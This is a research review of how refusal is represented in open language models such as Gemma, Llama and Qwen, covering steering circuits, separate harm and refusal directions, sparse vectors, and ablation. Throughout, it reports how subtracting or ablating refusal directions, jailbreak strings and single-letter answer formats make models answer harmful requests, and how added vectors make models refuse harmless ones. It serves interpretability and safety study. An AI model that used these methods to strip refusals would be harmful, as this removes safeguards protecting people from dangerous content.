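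They wanted to find the circuit behind this, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to produce the steered behaviour. A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Circuit studies usually patch activations between two different prompts and measure the effect on a single predicted token. Neither practice suits steering, because the prompt stays the same and the effect unfolds over a whole reply.

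Cheng and colleagues therefore compared a steered and an unsteered run of the same prompt, in four steps:

1. Generate the steered reply.
2. At each token of that reply, give both runs the same text so far and see which token each would write next.
3. Skip the positions where they agree. Where they differ, estimate how much each connection shifts the model from the unsteered choice to the steered one.
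4. Average these estimates over all positions and replies.

They repeated this with the unsteered reply as the shared text, to cover positive and negative steering and both kinds of reply.

Qwen has 195,865 connections after the steering layer, far too many to patch one at a time at every token. The researchers estimated each connection's importance from gradients instead:

importance ≈ (u − u₀) · ḡ

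In this formula, u is the earlier component's output with steering, and u₀ is its output without steering. The vector ḡ measures how sensitive the model's choice between the two tokens is to the later component's input, averaged over ten steering strengths from weak to full.

To test a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. If m is the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, the share of the effect that the circuit recovers is:

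faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(no steering)) / (m(full steering) − m(no steering))

Circuits containing about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen recovered 85% of the effect. The connections outside these circuits recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that the vector acts through a limited part of the network, though that part still includes 900 connections in Gemma and 16,100 in Qwen. The effect here is the preference between pairs of tokens, so recovering 85% of it doesn't mean that the circuit alone would produce 85% of the refusals.

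Adding and subtracting the vector seem to use much the same connections. Cheng and colleagues also mapped circuits in Gemma and Llama, each from a single kind of prompt and reply, such as harmless prompts with steered replies. Most of these circuits also recovered the steering effect well, and no one kind of prompt and reply consistently gave the best results.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

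The researchers trained two more vectors each for Gemma and Llama, at the same layer as the first. They trained one to make the desired replies more likely, and the other to make the model prefer a desired reply over an undesired one. Both steered the models about as well as the difference-in-means vector, but the three pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42.

Their circuits were much more alike. In each pair Cheng and colleagues compared, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with any one of the three vectors also recovered most of the effect of the other two, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

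Two refusal vectors can have low cosine similarity and still act through the same later components, so low similarity is weak evidence that a model has separate mechanisms for refusal.

The three vectors aren't fully independent, however. Cheng and colleagues trained the second and third using examples of models complying with harmful requests, which they produced by steering with the first. They also studied only refusal. Vectors for an unrelated behaviour, added at the same layer, might use many of the same connections, in which case part of the overlap would reflect how these models process any added vector.

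### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separable things. It decides how much to attend to each earlier token, and it copies information from the tokens it attends to. Researchers call the first part the QK circuit, after the "queries" and "keys" that it compares, and the second part the OV circuit, after "output" and "value". Leaving out some scaling, the head's output at token i is:

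output = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, and W determines what the head copies. The shares add up to 1. If a researcher adds the same vector s at every token and the shares stay fixed, the output becomes:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ + s) W = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W + sW

The head writes an extra sW wherever it looks, because the vector is at every token.

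Steering could also change where the head looks. The head computes the shares from a score for each pair of tokens, which in simplified form is xᵢMxⱼ, where M is another matrix. (The full calculation also takes the tokens' positions into account.) Adding s to both activations gives:

(xᵢ + s)M(xⱼ + s) = xᵢMxⱼ + xᵢMs + sMxⱼ + sMs

The terms xᵢMs and sMs add the same amount to the score of every token j, so they cancel when the head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Only sMxⱼ can redirect the head's attention.

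Cheng and colleagues measured how much each route matters by blocking it. To freeze the attention patterns, for example, they ran the unsteered model on the same text before each new token and made the steered model use its patterns. The table shows how many percentage points of steering success each model lost:

| Blocked route | Addition: Gemma | Addition: Llama | Addition: Qwen | Subtraction: Gemma | Subtraction: Llama | Subtraction: Qwen |
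|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads look | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 57 | 96 | 47 | 74 | 60 | 50 |
| Only the direct term sW | 35 | 86 | 17 | 60 | 38 | 46 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 29 | 50 | 60 | 23 | 76 | 33 |

Freezing all attention patterns lowered the score by an average of only 8.83 points, compared with 64 points for freezing what the heads copy. Blocking sW alone lowered it by 47 points, so much of the vector's effect through attention comes from heads copying the vector itself.

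Projecting sW onto the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. For some heads in Gemma, these include "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". Projecting sW gave meaningful words even for vectors that gave none when projected directly.

In all three models, freezing the attention patterns hurt subtraction more than addition, with an average loss of about 11 points versus 6. The difference may be real, since a long answer to a harmful request gives the attention heads more chances to attend to the wrong tokens than a short refusal does. But the gaps are small for tests of 100 prompts each, and the researchers scored addition by phrase matching and subtraction with Llama Guard. The other three routes show no consistent difference between subtraction and addition.

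The small role of attention patterns may also depend on adding the vector at every token. If a researcher steers only the last prompt token, as Zhu and Zhu did, later tokens can receive the vector's effects only by attending to that token, so attention patterns should matter more.

The MLPs remain the least understood part of the circuit. They receive about half of its most important connections, and blocking the vector's direct effect on them caused a drop of about 45 points, but Cheng and colleagues examined the attention heads much more closely.

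### Vectors with most of their entries removed

Cheng and colleagues also found that most of a refusal vector's thousands of entries are dispensable. They used the same gradients to estimate how much each entry contributes to steering per unit of its size, then set the low-scoring entries to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 85% of their entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. Even deleting about 40% of the entries at random did little harm in Gemma, which suggests that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions.

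At the extreme, addition and subtraction came apart. The table gives the results for the difference-in-means vectors:

| Model | Entries set to zero | Harmless requests refused after addition | Unsafe answers to harmful requests after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.9% | 93.5% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.2% | 19.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 97% | 85% |
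| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 96.5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 11.5% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | 98.5% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.0% | 80.5% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.4% | 4% | 49% |

Subtracting Llama's vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left still led to unsafe answers to 76% of harmful requests, but adding it induced refusal of only 4.5% of harmless ones. Llama's two learned vectors showed a similar difference at their sparsest settings. Qwen's vector also lost its ability to induce refusal first. In Gemma, subtraction weakened slightly before addition did.

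Removing more entries from the vector made the steered models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Llama's perplexity on this text was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with only nine entries left.

Setting entries to zero also shortens the vector, so the split may mean that removing refusal takes a weaker push than inducing it in Llama and Qwen. Harmful requests may lie closer to the point where the model changes its response than everyday harmless ones do. If so, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the models had dormant backups. Scaling the sparse vectors to the length of the originals would show whether adding them fails because the push is too weak or because the missing entries are needed.

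## Does the vector represent refusal or perceived harm?

The vector probably represents both refusal and perceived harm, in proportions that depend on the token position and layer it is taken from. At the last token of a request, a model's activations mainly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, they mainly separate requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. This matters for reversal because a model that stops refusing may still treat the request as harmful.

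### Three readings of one vector

Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in the usual contrastive prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ in at least three respects: whether the request is harmful, whether the model is going to refuse, and whether its reply is going to open with words such as "I cannot". The difference in means keeps all of these differences:

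r = h + d + w

Here h is the part of the vector that comes from recognising harm, d is the part that comes from a decision to refuse, and w is the part that comes from preparing the opening words. Any of them could be close to zero. If one part dominates, steering should have these effects:

| Main content of the vector | Adding it to a harmless request | Removing it from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
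| Perceived harm | The model judges the request harmful, and refuses for that reason | The model judges the request harmless, and answers |
| A decision to refuse | The model declines, but still judges the request harmless | The model answers, but still judges the request harmful |
| The opening words of a refusal | Refusal phrases become likelier, whatever the context | The model has trouble producing refusal phrases at all |

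Here, a model counts as judging a request harmful if it labels the request harmful when asked, or if its activations on the request resemble its activations on harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues chose vectors by their effects on refusal and left open what the vectors represent, but their appendix contains a few small tests that bear on this question.

### Can the model still say the words?

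In one of these tests, Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B to say "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb". With the refusal direction removed, the model repeated the sentence exactly. The unmodified model also repeated it, then offered to help with something else, as it does after a real refusal.

Removing the direction therefore doesn't work by blocking refusal phrases everywhere. But this test used only one prompt, and copying a sentence from the prompt is easier than generating one without it. The vector might still make a model more likely to open a reply with a refusal phrase that isn't in the prompt.

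A model's decision to refuse is hard to separate from the opening words of its reply because the two nearly always occur together. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected more than 36,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to open-ended questions about hazardous subjects. The first token was "I" in 99.5% of the refusals and in 1.7% of the other replies. Part of this overlap comes from their method, since they detected refusals by phrases such as "I cannot".

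Some evidence that a refusal direction can represent the opening words comes from a different kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers to find a refusal direction, then used a sparse autoencoder to break it into features. Most of the features concerned style, such as hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one produced the opening token, and the direction's causal effect came through that token. Because the refusals were compared with wrong answers rather than with answers to harmless requests, this direction was unlikely to contain anything about harm.

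Training can also separate the wording of a refusal from the reasons for it. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the replies used in safety training into a statement of refusal and a rationale. Training on the rationales alone preserved safety and reduced over-refusal. A model can evidently learn to handle harmful requests safely without training on stock refusal phrases, so those phrases and the recognition of harm needn't share a representation.

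### The reasons a steered model gives

The best-known evidence for perceived harm is Arditi and colleagues' yoga example. The steered model, Gemma 7B, responded that the poses can strain the body and that nobody should attempt them without guidance. It also refused to explain a machine learning algorithm on the grounds that people can use it maliciously, and to list present continuous verbs on the grounds that this would be "illegal and unethical".

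One would expect these replies if the vector represents perceived harm, but also if the model has simply started to refuse and has to finish the sentence. Most refusals in its training probably cited harm, so the words "I am unable to provide" may be enough to make a claim of harm likely. The reply about verbs contains no example of harm the list could do, which fits either explanation.

A simple control would be to give the unsteered model the first few words of a refusal and let it continue. If it still called yoga dangerous, the reason would have come from those words, not from the vector. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a matched pair in which the reason given depended on which vector was added, which suggests that the vector has some influence on the reason.

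### Two places in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, made the most direct attempt to distinguish how models represent harm from how they represent refusal. They first observed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when they left out the chat template's marker tokens after the user's request. The last token of the request can already attend to the whole request, so something relevant to refusal must happen at the markers.

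They therefore compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. To separate harm from refusal, they needed prompts on which the two disagree, so they collected four kinds:

- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmless requests that the model answered
- harmful requests that the model answered
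- harmless requests that the model refused

The first two kinds gave them reference clusters, with mean activations μ and ν. They could then ask which cluster a misclassified prompt resembles more, for example with a difference in cosine similarities:

s(x) = cos(x, μ) − cos(x, ν)

A positive score means the activation x is closer to the refused harmful requests. A harmful request that the model answers should have a positive score if activations reflect harm and a negative score if they reflect refusal.

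Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model answered them. At the end of the template, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so the harmful requests it answered were grouped with answered harmless ones, and the harmless requests it refused were grouped with refused harmful ones. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request grouped both answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones by harm in all their models, which came from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

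Clustering can't show whether the vector represents refusal or perceived harm, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. By the end of the template, the model might have misjudged how harmful some requests are. Activations there would then still reflect harm as the model perceives it, and the misjudgement would explain why it refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one.

### A question that reverses the usual reply

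They next computed a difference-in-means vector at each position. They call the vector from the end of the request the harmfulness direction, and the vector from the end of the template the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Yet adding either made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone couldn't show whether the two directions did different things.

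Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion task". They put the user's request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, harm goes with a negative reply. In this task it goes with an affirmative one, so a vector that makes a request seem harmful and a vector that promotes negative words should have opposite effects. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

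| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No (added) |

The harmfulness direction passes this test. Adding it makes a model refuse an ordinary request but say "Certainly" here, so it can't simply be promoting refusal words. Subtracting it has the opposite effect, making the model say that a request for a bomb could do no harm.

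The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. On the cake request, the answer stays at "No", which might only mean that steering had no effect. The bomb request is more informative because steering changes the answer to "No", away from a judgement of harm. In this context, though, "No" is a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made this point. One of the authors replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting tokens that the model has learned to refuse with. The author expected that, without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the model would decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

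So the test is good evidence that the two directions differ, and that the earlier one concerns harm. It doesn't show whether the later one represents a decision to refuse or just a preference for negative words. The repeated-sentence test doesn't show this either, because it measured whether a model without the direction can produce a refusal phrase when told to, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested what the direction promotes.

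It is also uncertain whether Arditi and colleagues' vector is the same as Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction. It could come from any marker after the request, and a vector from a marker before the last one might contain more information about harm.

### The separation in other models

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026), Kompella and Mahajan found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction from replies in which the model refused or complied. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer.

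The model often answered harmful requests in Indian languages that it would have refused in English. Yet its harm directions in the middle of the network were almost the same across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to turn the detection into a refusal. However, the harm vector had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, so weaker detection may explain part of the gap in refusals.

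Adding the harm direction at every step of the reply restored refusal on 65% of harmful prompts that the model had answered, but caused refusal on only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts makes sense if the model refuses once the harm signal passes some threshold, because harmful prompts start closer to that threshold.

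The refusal direction, by contrast, produced a refusal in at most one of five cases. The test is tiny, but it shows why a direction that separates refusals from answers doesn't automatically control refusal. It may record an outcome that other parts of the model have already determined.

The separation also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked Zhao and colleagues' two positions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar at about layer 12 of 32, where *HARC* describes them as tightly coupled, and were nearly orthogonal in the late layers. The researchers found the same general structure in five model families.

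This complicates the picture for steering, because researchers usually intervene near the middle of the network. Adding a vector there could make a request seem more harmful and push the model toward refusal at the same time, even if later layers keep the two apart. The cosine similarity c between the two directions gives a rough idea of the size of this side effect. Adding r moves an activation along the harmfulness direction by:

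c |r|

A tenth of the push goes toward perceived harm when c = 0.1, and most of it does when c = 0.8. Anyone who claims that the vector represents refusal rather than harm therefore has to specify the layer.

### Separate features for harm and refusal

Sparse autoencoders can divide a model's activations more finely than a comparison of two directions can. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used them to look for separate harm and refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

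Yeo and colleagues selected features much as in that later work, but separately for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the set for every category. They reasoned that features needed for every kind of harm probably represent refusal itself, while features specific to some categories probably represent the harm, such as violence or drugs.

They tested this by suppressing one group of features while holding the other at its original values. Suppressing the shared features removed far more refusals than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category the specific ones came from. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did little. This would be expected if the harm features act through the refusal features, because changing the harm features could not affect the reply while the refusal features were held fixed.

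When Yeo and colleagues let the refusal features respond, suppressing the harm features did affect them:

| Measure | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random features | Llama, harm features | Llama, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rate of refusal features | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in the probability of opening with "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Harm features therefore seem to come first and drive refusal features, which then drive the reply. The effect was much larger than for random features, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have produced it.

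The harm and refusal labels are less certain than the causal order. Yeo and colleagues sorted features into the two groups by how many categories each feature served, so a feature for harm in general would count as a refusal feature. Because they began with the features closest to the refusal direction, both groups are fairly close to it. This closeness fits a vector that mixes harm and refusal better than one that represents either alone. Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern for whole directions, with the harmfulness direction varying more across risk categories than the refusal direction.

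### When a harmful request gets past refusal

Jailbreaks offer another way to compare refusal and perceived harm, because they suppress refusal without directly editing the activations. If the model represents the two separately, it might still represent the request as harmful while answering it.

Zou and colleagues reported a similar result in their 2023 work on representation engineering. They used contrastive prompts to find a representation of harmfulness in Vicuna, an open chat model, and this representation still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones under a jailbreak. According to Arditi and colleagues, amplifying it also made the model refuse more harmful requests, even with jailbreaks present.

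In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a jailbreak string after a request lowered activation along their refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. They note that this contrasts with Zou and colleagues' result. The contrast suggests that the two teams had found different things, but they used different models, and Arditi and colleagues examined only one such string.

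Zhao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Jailbreak prompts generally scored low on refusal at the end of the template, but some still scored high on harm at the end of the request. They used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the harm cluster it falls into. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it identified 75% of the harmful prompts for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard couldn't have done this if the harm signal had disappeared along with the refusal.

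But the harm signal doesn't always survive a jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, point out that Zou and colleagues had studied only two kinds of jailbreak in one model. Ball and colleagues used 26 kinds and seven models, and computed a harmfulness vector at the last token of the request. To keep wording from influencing the vector, they paired each harmful question with a harmless one that used most of the same words. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless questions, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

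In most of the models, perceived harm was consistently lower when a jailbreak succeeded. So when refusal fails, the model's judgement of harm has often weakened too, and the failure is not confined to a later step. But Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between how far perceived harm fell and how often the jailbreak worked. If refusal depended on perceived harm alone, larger drops should have removed more refusals.

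*HARC* may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of jailbreak. The first lowered refusal and left perceived harm intact, the second lowered perceived harm and left refusal active, and the third lowered both. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on which jailbreak it used. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision, because the model complied even though refusal was still active.

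### The same question in another format

Changing a question's format can also stop a model from refusing. Epifantsev and colleagues took a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and rewrote the questions to work without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open-ended versions but almost never the multiple-choice ones.

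The model refused multiple-choice questions less often because it was instructed to reply with a single letter. On questions that it usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice, adding this instruction cut the probability of a refusal token from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice, without asking for a letter, left the probability at roughly 0.34 to 0.52.

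The refusal direction followed the format too. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the direction and the activations at layer 11:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests, for reference | about 0.34 |
| Questions the model usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests, for reference | about 0.03 |

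Adding four options to a question about a dangerous substance doesn't make it safer, so if the direction represented how harmful the content is, it should have stayed about the same. Epifantsev and colleagues see their result as extending Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, with the format determining whether the refusal part becomes active.

That is plausible, but they didn't measure a separate harmfulness direction. The multiple-choice version looks like an exam, and the model may treat exam questions as less harmful. The fall would also occur if the direction represented the response's opening words, since a model about to write "B" would not be preparing to write "I cannot". The pattern was much weaker in their other model, Qwen3 8B.

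They also tested whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. Ablating the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. The rise is small, but it suggests that the letter had displaced part of the refusal. In Qwen3 8B, ablation didn't restore refusal.

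The finding raises a concern about the reply inversion task, which also demands a fixed answer. If such instructions suppress refusal, a model that would otherwise have refused may output "No" because the format allows few other replies. The task could then make the refusal direction look more superficial than it is.

### What happens to the judgement of harm when refusal is removed?

If the vector represents perceived harm, subtracting or ablating it should make the model answer a harmful request because it judges the request harmless. If the vector represents the decision to refuse or the opening words of a refusal, the model should answer even though it still judges the request harmful.

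In one example, Arditi and colleagues showed Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should accept and which it should reject. With the refusal direction removed, the model gave the same verdicts as before. It accepted a detective story and a list of sights in Paris, and rejected explicit erotica, instructions for a petrol bomb and a racist manifesto.

The altered model gave the same verdicts as the unmodified one, but for different reasons. The unmodified model had described the petrol bomb as illegal and potentially dangerous. The altered model's explanation was that it would reject the request because the question was factual rather than creative. It may have kept its judgement of harm but lost the ability to explain it, or it may have lost part of that judgement and sorted the requests by some other cue. It may also just have been describing how chat models usually behave.

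Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that a model can still judge a request harmful after it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of their harmfulness. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, and it could leave this representation intact where ablation doesn't.

How much ablation should damage the harm signal depends again on the cosine similarity c. Ablating the refusal direction from a harmfulness vector of length 1 leaves a vector of length:

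√(1 − c²)

Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of 0.1 between the refusal and harm directions in Llama 2, so ablating the refusal direction would leave 99.5% of the harm direction's length. If the similarity were 0.8 in some middle layer, 60% would remain. Ablating at every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues did, would therefore weaken perceived harm most in the layers where the two directions are closest. Even a small loss might matter if later layers depend on the removed part.

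A direct test would be to ablate the refusal direction, confirm that the model now answers harmful requests, and then ask it whether those requests could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues come close in their examples, but they add the refusal direction rather than ablating it.

The outcome would also determine what counts as undoing a refusal. Suppose a researcher makes a model refuse a question about yoga by adding the harmfulness direction, then gets it to answer by subtracting the refusal direction. If the two directions are separate, the reply returns to normal but the model still represents yoga as harmful, and it might say so if asked. The researcher would have to subtract the harmfulness direction to reverse that judgement as well.

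## Is there one refusal direction or several?

Ablating one well-chosen direction usually stops a model from refusing harmful requests, but ablating other directions can also work, and many refusals given for other reasons remain. Adding almost any refusal-related vector makes a model refuse, whereas ablating the same vector often changes little. This difference suggests that refusal involves several directions, though much of it could also arise if every kind of refusal led to one shared step.

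### What the single-direction claim says

Arditi and colleagues claim that each of the 13 models they studied has one direction that can both remove and induce refusal. They did not test whether this is the only such direction or whether every refusal depends on it. They searched for one direction that worked and ablated it on harmful requests, and they call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find such directions.

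Even for harmful requests, the effect of removing the direction depends on the rest of the prompt. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 requests from the HarmBench dataset, but with only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's default system prompt, which contains standing instructions and safety guidelines. Adding the system prompt lowered the rate for the two larger Llama 2 models from above 60% to below 7%, while three Qwen models stayed above 74% with or without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the system prompt fully explains this. The results do fit the later finding by Wang and colleagues that one direction controls safety refusals but not refusals caused by an instruction.

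### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

The broadest test of the simple reading is *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026). They took prompts that a model should decline from four public datasets and sorted them into 11 kinds:

- Six kinds raise safety or content-policy problems: general safety, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and a second set of harmful requests from another dataset.
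- Two kinds ask for something the model can't do. "Unsupported" requests need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person with a body or a past.
- Two kinds, "incomplete" and "indeterminate", are too vague or ambiguous to answer.
- One kind comes from XSTest and carries the label "over-refusal".

The last label is misleading because the XSTest vector is another safety vector. According to the paper's appendix, it contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them.

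For Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. They describe the typical cosine similarity between two vectors in Gemma as 0.4 to 0.6. The full range runs from −0.06 for XSTest and incomplete requests to 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, with an average of 0.55. The seven safety-related vectors form one cluster and the other four form another. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because vectors from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

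The kinds of refusal are therefore geometrically distinct, but a cosine similarity of 0.5 is also far from the near-zero value that two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have. Some of that overlap comes from the method. All the vectors except the XSTest one are calculated by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts, so they start from roughly the same point. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, and the 60° angle at the harmless corner gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The shared baseline alone could therefore produce this similarity between two kinds of refusal that have nothing else in common.

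### Almost any of the vectors induces refusal

Joad and colleagues added each vector while each model answered 200 prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Nearly every vector made all three models refuse at least 90% of each kind.

There were three exceptions. In Llama, the humanizing vector raised refusals to 88% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmless ones, and the incomplete-requests vector raised them to only 65% and 70%. In Qwen, the incomplete-requests vector had no clear effect, with refusals at 50% and 47%.

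The paper concludes that the vectors all work like a single control knob for how often the model refuses. But once a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rate can't show any remaining difference between vectors. At about a third of full strength, the four non-safety vectors made Gemma refuse 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 56 to 82% for the seven safety-related ones. So all the vectors can produce near-total refusal, but some need much more strength to do it.

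### Ablating most of them does little

Ablation gave very different results. For each model, Joad and colleagues pooled more than 200 prompts that the model normally refused, covering all 11 kinds. They ablated one vector at a time, at every layer, and counted how many refusals turned into answers. In the paper's main table, the 11 vectors reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the vector and the model. In Gemma, none reversed more than 14.1%.

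The same table ends with a vector described as a mixture of all 11 kinds, which reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. This looks like strong evidence that removing refusal requires covering many kinds at once. However, the detailed results in the appendix assign those three figures to other vectors. Qwen's belongs to a vector from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. The other two belong to the best of five samples from a mixture filtered for clear-cut refusals. The appendix gives these percentages of refusals reversed:

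| Prompts used for the vector | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, least effective | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| One kind, most effective | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Equal numbers of all 11 kinds, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| All kinds, filtered for clear-cut refusals, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| WildGuardMix only, filtered by the dataset's refusal labels | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

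(The most effective single vector in Qwen is the XSTest one, for which the main table gives 73.5% instead of 91.8%.)

The vector from an equal mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal beat the best single-kind vector only in Gemma. In all three models it did worse than the vector from filtered WildGuardMix prompts alone. The general-safety vector also comes from WildGuardMix, yet it reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. How the researchers filtered the prompts evidently mattered at least as much as how many kinds of refusal the prompts covered.

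Some of the failures are also hard to explain by separate routes for different kinds of refusal. In Gemma, one of the safety vectors reversed none of the safety and content-policy refusals, although the filtered WildGuardMix vector reversed 95.7% of them. This suggests the first vector was a poor one. It may have come from an unsuitable layer or token, or zero may have been the wrong value for its component.

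The paper's text and main table seem to disagree about safety refusals. According to the text, ablating the safety direction sharply reduces them, but in the table, the general-safety vector reverses few refusals of any kind. The claim in the text comes from a separate test with 47 prompts of each kind. After ablation, Gemma refused no prompts about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but still refused 34 to 45% of the four non-safety kinds. The paper doesn't specify how the researchers computed the safety direction for this test. That direction may have been closer to the filtered WildGuardMix vector, which in Gemma reversed nearly all content-policy refusals but only 25% of the others. The gap was much smaller in the other models, Qwen (92.4% versus 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% versus 53.3%).

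### Why one direction was enough in 2024

Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals with one direction in each of 13 models, which also included Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The two results are compatible because the studies chose and tested their vectors differently.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues searched many layers and tokens for the vector whose ablation worked best. Joad and colleagues fixed one layer and token for each model and used the vector that each kind of prompt produced there. Arditi and colleagues also computed their vectors from 128 harmful prompts drawn from four datasets, so those vectors were already mixtures in a sense. They tested ablation only on harmful requests, whereas Joad and colleagues' pool included requests for unsupported tasks and questions with missing information.

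The earlier result shows that there is a direction whose removal stops most safety refusals. The later result shows that an arbitrary refusal vector is unlikely to be that direction, and that even a vector that stops most safety refusals does not stop some refusals made for other reasons.

### Two explanations for the asymmetry

The obvious explanation for why addition and ablation have different effects is that a model has several mechanisms for refusal, each of which still works when the others are ablated.

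But the same contrast can arise with only one route. Suppose that every refusal depends on a single direction u, and that each of the 11 vectors points only partly along u because it also contains something specific to its kind. Let s be the cosine similarity between a vector and u. If the specific parts are all orthogonal to one another, two such vectors have a similarity of s². Adding a vector of length 10 pushes the model 10s along u. If an activation lies along u, ablating the vector leaves a share of 1 − s² of the signal in place:

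| Similarity to u (s) | Similarity between two vectors (s²) | Push along u from addition | Signal along u left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 7 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 75% |

A researcher can compensate for a poorly aligned vector by adding more of it, but ablation has no adjustable strength. With similarities like those in Gemma, every vector would induce refusal and none would reliably remove it, even if the model had a single refusal direction. So this difference between inducing and removing refusal isn't enough to determine how many routes there are.

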